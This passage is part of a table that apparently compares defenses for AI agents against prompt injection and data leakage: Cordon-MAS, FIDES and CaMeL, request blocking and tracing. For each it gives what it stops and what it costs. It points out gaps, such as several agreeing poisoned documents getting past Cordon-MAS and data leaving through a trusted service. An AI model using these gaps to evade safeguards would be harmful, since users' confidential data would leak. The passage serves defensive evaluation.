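| Cordon-MAS | Stops most single documents, but not several that agree | Untested | Untested | No answer to 40% of questions, and 2.8 times the cost |
| FIDES and CaMeL | No protection | Stop actions that the rules cover | Stop it through channels that the rules cover | Fewer completed tasks |
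| Request blocking | No protection | No protection inside the company | Stops it unless a trusted service passes the data on | Fewer links and images |
| Tracing | Helps after somebody notices | Helps after somebody notices | Too late to recover the data | Detailed logs of confidential text |
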